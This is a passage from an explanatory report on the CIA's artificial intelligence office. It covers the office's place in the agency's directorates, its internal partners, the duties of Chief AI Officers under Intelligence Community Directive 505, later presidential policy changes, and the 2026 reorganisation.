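Soong said the next goal was to put smaller models and agents on equipment for officers in remote or hostile places, with little or no connection to headquarters. Those models would have to run outside the shared platform, so the AI office would find it harder to update them or see how people were using them.

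## The office's place in the CIA, from organisational documents

In 2024, and probably from its founding until the 2026 reorganisation, Raman's AI office was part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), the CIA division for information technology, data, cyber and open-source work. The best evidence is Rector's job title, as given by AFCEA, which places his office in the DDI. The CIA's own charts are not detailed enough to show where the office belonged. An undated one shows the five directorates and the mission centers, but not the offices inside them.

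The head of the DDI had the title Deputy Director for Digital Innovation, which is easy to confuse with deputy director of the CIA. Burns, then the agency's director, appointed Gallina to the post in February 2024, according to a CIA press release (2024). She had been the directorate's associate deputy director and, before that, the agency's Chief Information Officer. Raman therefore worked under Gallina, as she had under Ewbank, and Gallina answered to Burns. There may have been a manager between Raman and the head of the directorate, but Ewbank personally chose Raman for the job, which suggests that Raman reported directly to her.

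### What the directorate combined

The CIA created the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI) on October 1, 2015, its first new directorate in more than fifty years. Director John Brennan had announced the plan to staff that March. He wanted digital work "at the very center of all our mission endeavors", according to *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015), a report in the government technology trade publication FCW.

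Most of the DDI's parts were much older. Its open-source branch goes back to a service that began monitoring foreign broadcasts in February 1941, and its hacking units grew out of the directorates for operations and for science and technology. By October 2024, according to the CIA, the DDI also included the office that defends the agency's networks, a group that works with private innovators, and the Office of Acquisition Management, which deals with contractors.

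The DDI was a convenient place for an AI office because it had people working on what the CIA needs to put a model into service, which is data, computers, a security approval and usually a contract with a supplier. On contracting, for example, the AI office worked with the CIA's procurement executive and held its first "reverse industry days" for companies in the winter of 2023–24, then evaluated their submissions that spring, according to Rector's account.

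The drawback was that most of the people meant to use AI worked in other directorates. Analysts, for example, belonged to the Directorate of Analysis, and officers who recruit foreign sources to the Directorate of Operations. Raman could offer them tools and training, but she probably could not order them to change how they worked. The AI governance council therefore makes sense, because it gives the other directorates a say in rules they will have to follow.

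The AI office would have had more influence outside the directorates. In October 2025, Ratcliffe moved the CIA's hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, out of the DDI and made it a mission center. The Record's cybersecurity news report *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* says that the center's leaders now report directly to Ratcliffe and that its work has priority for resources and staff. As far as is publicly known, the AI office had neither advantage.

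### Raman's partners inside the agency

GovCIO Media & Research reported that at the Reston conference Raman described working closely with several senior officials. She needed the chief data officer because AI requires data "in bulk", and the chief information officer because it requires suitable computers and networks. She worked with the general counsel and the privacy and civil liberties officer because everything the office develops must comply with the law.

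The CIA created the role of chief data officer when it set up the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), according to an undated CIA page. In 2024 the agency described a "Digital C-Suite" inside the DDI that included the chief data officer, the chief information officer and the chief information security officer. It did not list the chief AI officer, although Raman had held that title for months, but the list may be incomplete.

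The general counsel and the privacy officer do not appear among the DDI's components. This is sensible, because a lawyer deciding whether an AI tool is legal should not work for the executive who wants to introduce it.

Raman's job is harder to separate from that of the Chief Technology Officer. Mulchandani held that post from 2022 to 2025, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that then made him a visiting fellow. He shaped the CIA's technology strategy and promoted AI, advanced computing and other new technologies. Bajak (2024) wrote in Fortune that Mulchandani was "marshaling the tools" for generative AI, which sounds much like Raman's work.

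The main difference was that Mulchandani covered technology as a whole, while Raman covered only AI and ran an office that supplied models and training. Either of them might have led a decision about which company's language model the agency should buy. The Hoover Institution was also introducing Mulchandani as a new fellow, so it had a reason to emphasise his part in the CIA's AI work.

### What Directive 505 requires

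Raman's second title, Chief AI Officer, comes with duties set outside the CIA. The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

The directive created a Chief AI Officer for the whole community and gave the head of each agency 30 days to name one in writing. The CIA had been using the title for Raman since at least the previous March, so in her case the directive mostly defined a job that she already had. The two levels divide the work as follows:

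| Subject | The community's Chief AI Officer | Each agency's Chief AI Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sets AI strategy for the community and chairs a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers | Speaks for the agency on AI and coordinates its AI work, including purchasing, staffing and money |
| Risk | Writes a common framework for managing risk | Oversees each system from development until the agency stops using it |
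| Errors and misuse | Receives reports from agencies where appropriate | Receives internal reports of misuse and sets up procedures for wrong or biased results |
| Disruptive changes | Warns other agencies as appropriate | Gives 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously harm another agency's work |
| Classified data | Develops guidelines on which models could reveal it | Decides whether each of the agency's models could reveal it |

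The last of these duties has large practical consequences. If a model could reproduce classified data it has processed, its output normally takes the highest classification found in that data. If the CIA trained a model on top secret reports and an officer used it to summarise newspaper articles, the summary would be top secret by default, even though the articles are public. Officers may use a lower marking if existing classification guidance justifies it. The rule is still a good reason to keep secret documents out of a model's training and let the software look them up when needed.

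The agency's Chief AI Officer must also approve in advance any use of "malicious techniques" against its AI. For instance, a tester needs this approval before trying to trick a model into revealing secrets.

Other parts of the directive apply to everyone who works with AI. Intelligence officers remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to reject its findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced intelligence they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. These rules apply to the report that the CIA generated with AI and disclosed in April 2026, so somebody at the agency was responsible for its contents even if no human helped write it.

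The directive gives the Chief AI Officer no general power to veto an AI system. The power to waive the minimum safeguards belongs to the agency, which must report any waiver within three days. Under the directive, Chief AI Officers "should be senior officials" but do not have to report to the head of the agency, so Raman's position inside a directorate was compatible with the rules.

### Which rules are in force

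Two versions of ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, are public. The original gave the intelligence community's head of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility a part in preventing bias and ensuring compliance with non-discrimination law. ODNI later removed this official from the text to comply with Trump's orders of January 20, 2025. The amended version keeps the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the duties of the agencies' Chief AI Officers. It still refers to Chief AI Officers appointed under the revoked executive order of October 2023.

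The amended version is the latest known, but part of it is now out of date. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which cancelled and replaced President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, National Security Memorandum 25, along with "associated guidance". The administration complained in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the Biden policy had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

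Directive 505 takes its restrictions on AI use and its minimum safeguards from the Biden policy and a companion document, so those provisions now refer to cancelled rules. The rest of the directive probably still applies, because the directive also rests on the National Security Act and a later intelligence law, and Trump's memorandum does not name it. The memorandum also orders intelligence agencies to update their existing policies, which suggests that it did not abolish them all. ODNI may have issued a new version of the directive since the memorandum.

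The new memorandum does not mention Chief AI Officers. It makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for the lawful use of AI and leaves the details to a policy on national security systems that was due by early September 2026. National security systems are government computer systems for intelligence, military and similar work, and presumably include most of the CIA's.

Some of the memorandum's other orders overlap with what Raman's office already does. One calls for "joint AI data and model exchanges" across the national security agencies by early October, and the CIA already has a catalogue with a similar name. The officials in charge of the exchanges are the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the director of the National Security Agency. The CIA's catalogue could become part of the new system, or the government could end up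 running both.

Civilian agencies follow different White House rules from intelligence agencies. At the Reston conference, Brian Peretti of the Treasury Department said that his agency had to set up a governance board and publish its uses of AI. Directive 505 requires much less public disclosure. An intelligence agency keeps an inventory of its restricted uses and waivers and gives it to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer on request. This is one reason outsiders can learn more about AI at the Treasury than at the CIA.

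The two sets of rules may become more alike. Trump's memorandum says the policy for national security systems should match the civilian rules, such as the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, as far as appropriate. M-25-21 also relies on Chief AI Officers, so the CIA will probably keep the title.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In his speech of June 30, 2026, Ratcliffe said that the CIA had recently turned the DDI into the Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS), which concentrates on "core functions like cybersecurity and advanced data and infrastructure services" and has no offensive cyber or open-source duties. The changes came in stages, since the Center for Cyber Intelligence had left the DDI the previous October, though FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* presented them as one restructuring. Ratcliffe did not say who had taken over the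 open-source work.

Two other changes described in the speech affect the AI office, wherever it is now placed in the agency. One is a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and make it easier to find and combine. If it succeeds, it will help meet the need for bulk data that Raman described in Reston.

The other is faster purchasing. Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment then took at least nine more. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it had made nearly 400 in the previous six months. He did not say how many involved AI. The agency has also opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, a job the AI office had partly done for itself with its industry days.

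Ratcliffe ranked emerging technologies alongside China as his top priority. He said it would not be misplaced to compare the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Like Raman, he insisted that people would still make the decisions. But while Raman and Rector had both stressed governance in 2024, Ratcliffe talked about speed and "smart risks", and did not mention privacy or the testing of models.

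He also did not say where the AI office went, and no later official statement seems to settle it. A CIA page on the agency's leaders lists the DMS among Ratcliffe's new organisations but omits the AI office. MeriTalk's report of Soong's webinar shows that the office still existed in early 2026 but does not name its directorate.

Older CIA pages do not help establish the office's place in the agency. The undated page on the DDI still groups AI with cyber collection and open-source work, so it must have been written before the Center for Cyber Intelligence left the DDI in October 2025. The Record reported in spring 2026 that the agency was updating its website. The count of eleven mission centers on the CIA's *Organization* page may also be out of date, because Ratcliffe has created new centers and broken up the one for transnational and technology issues.

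The AI office most likely moved into the DMS with the rest of the old directorate. Ratcliffe named two duties that the DMS had lost, and AI was not one of them. The office also depends on the data and computing services that stayed. Still, he left AI out of his description of the DMS and discussed it separately at the end of the speech. He had already moved one unit he considered a priority out of the DDI, and he could have done the same with AI.
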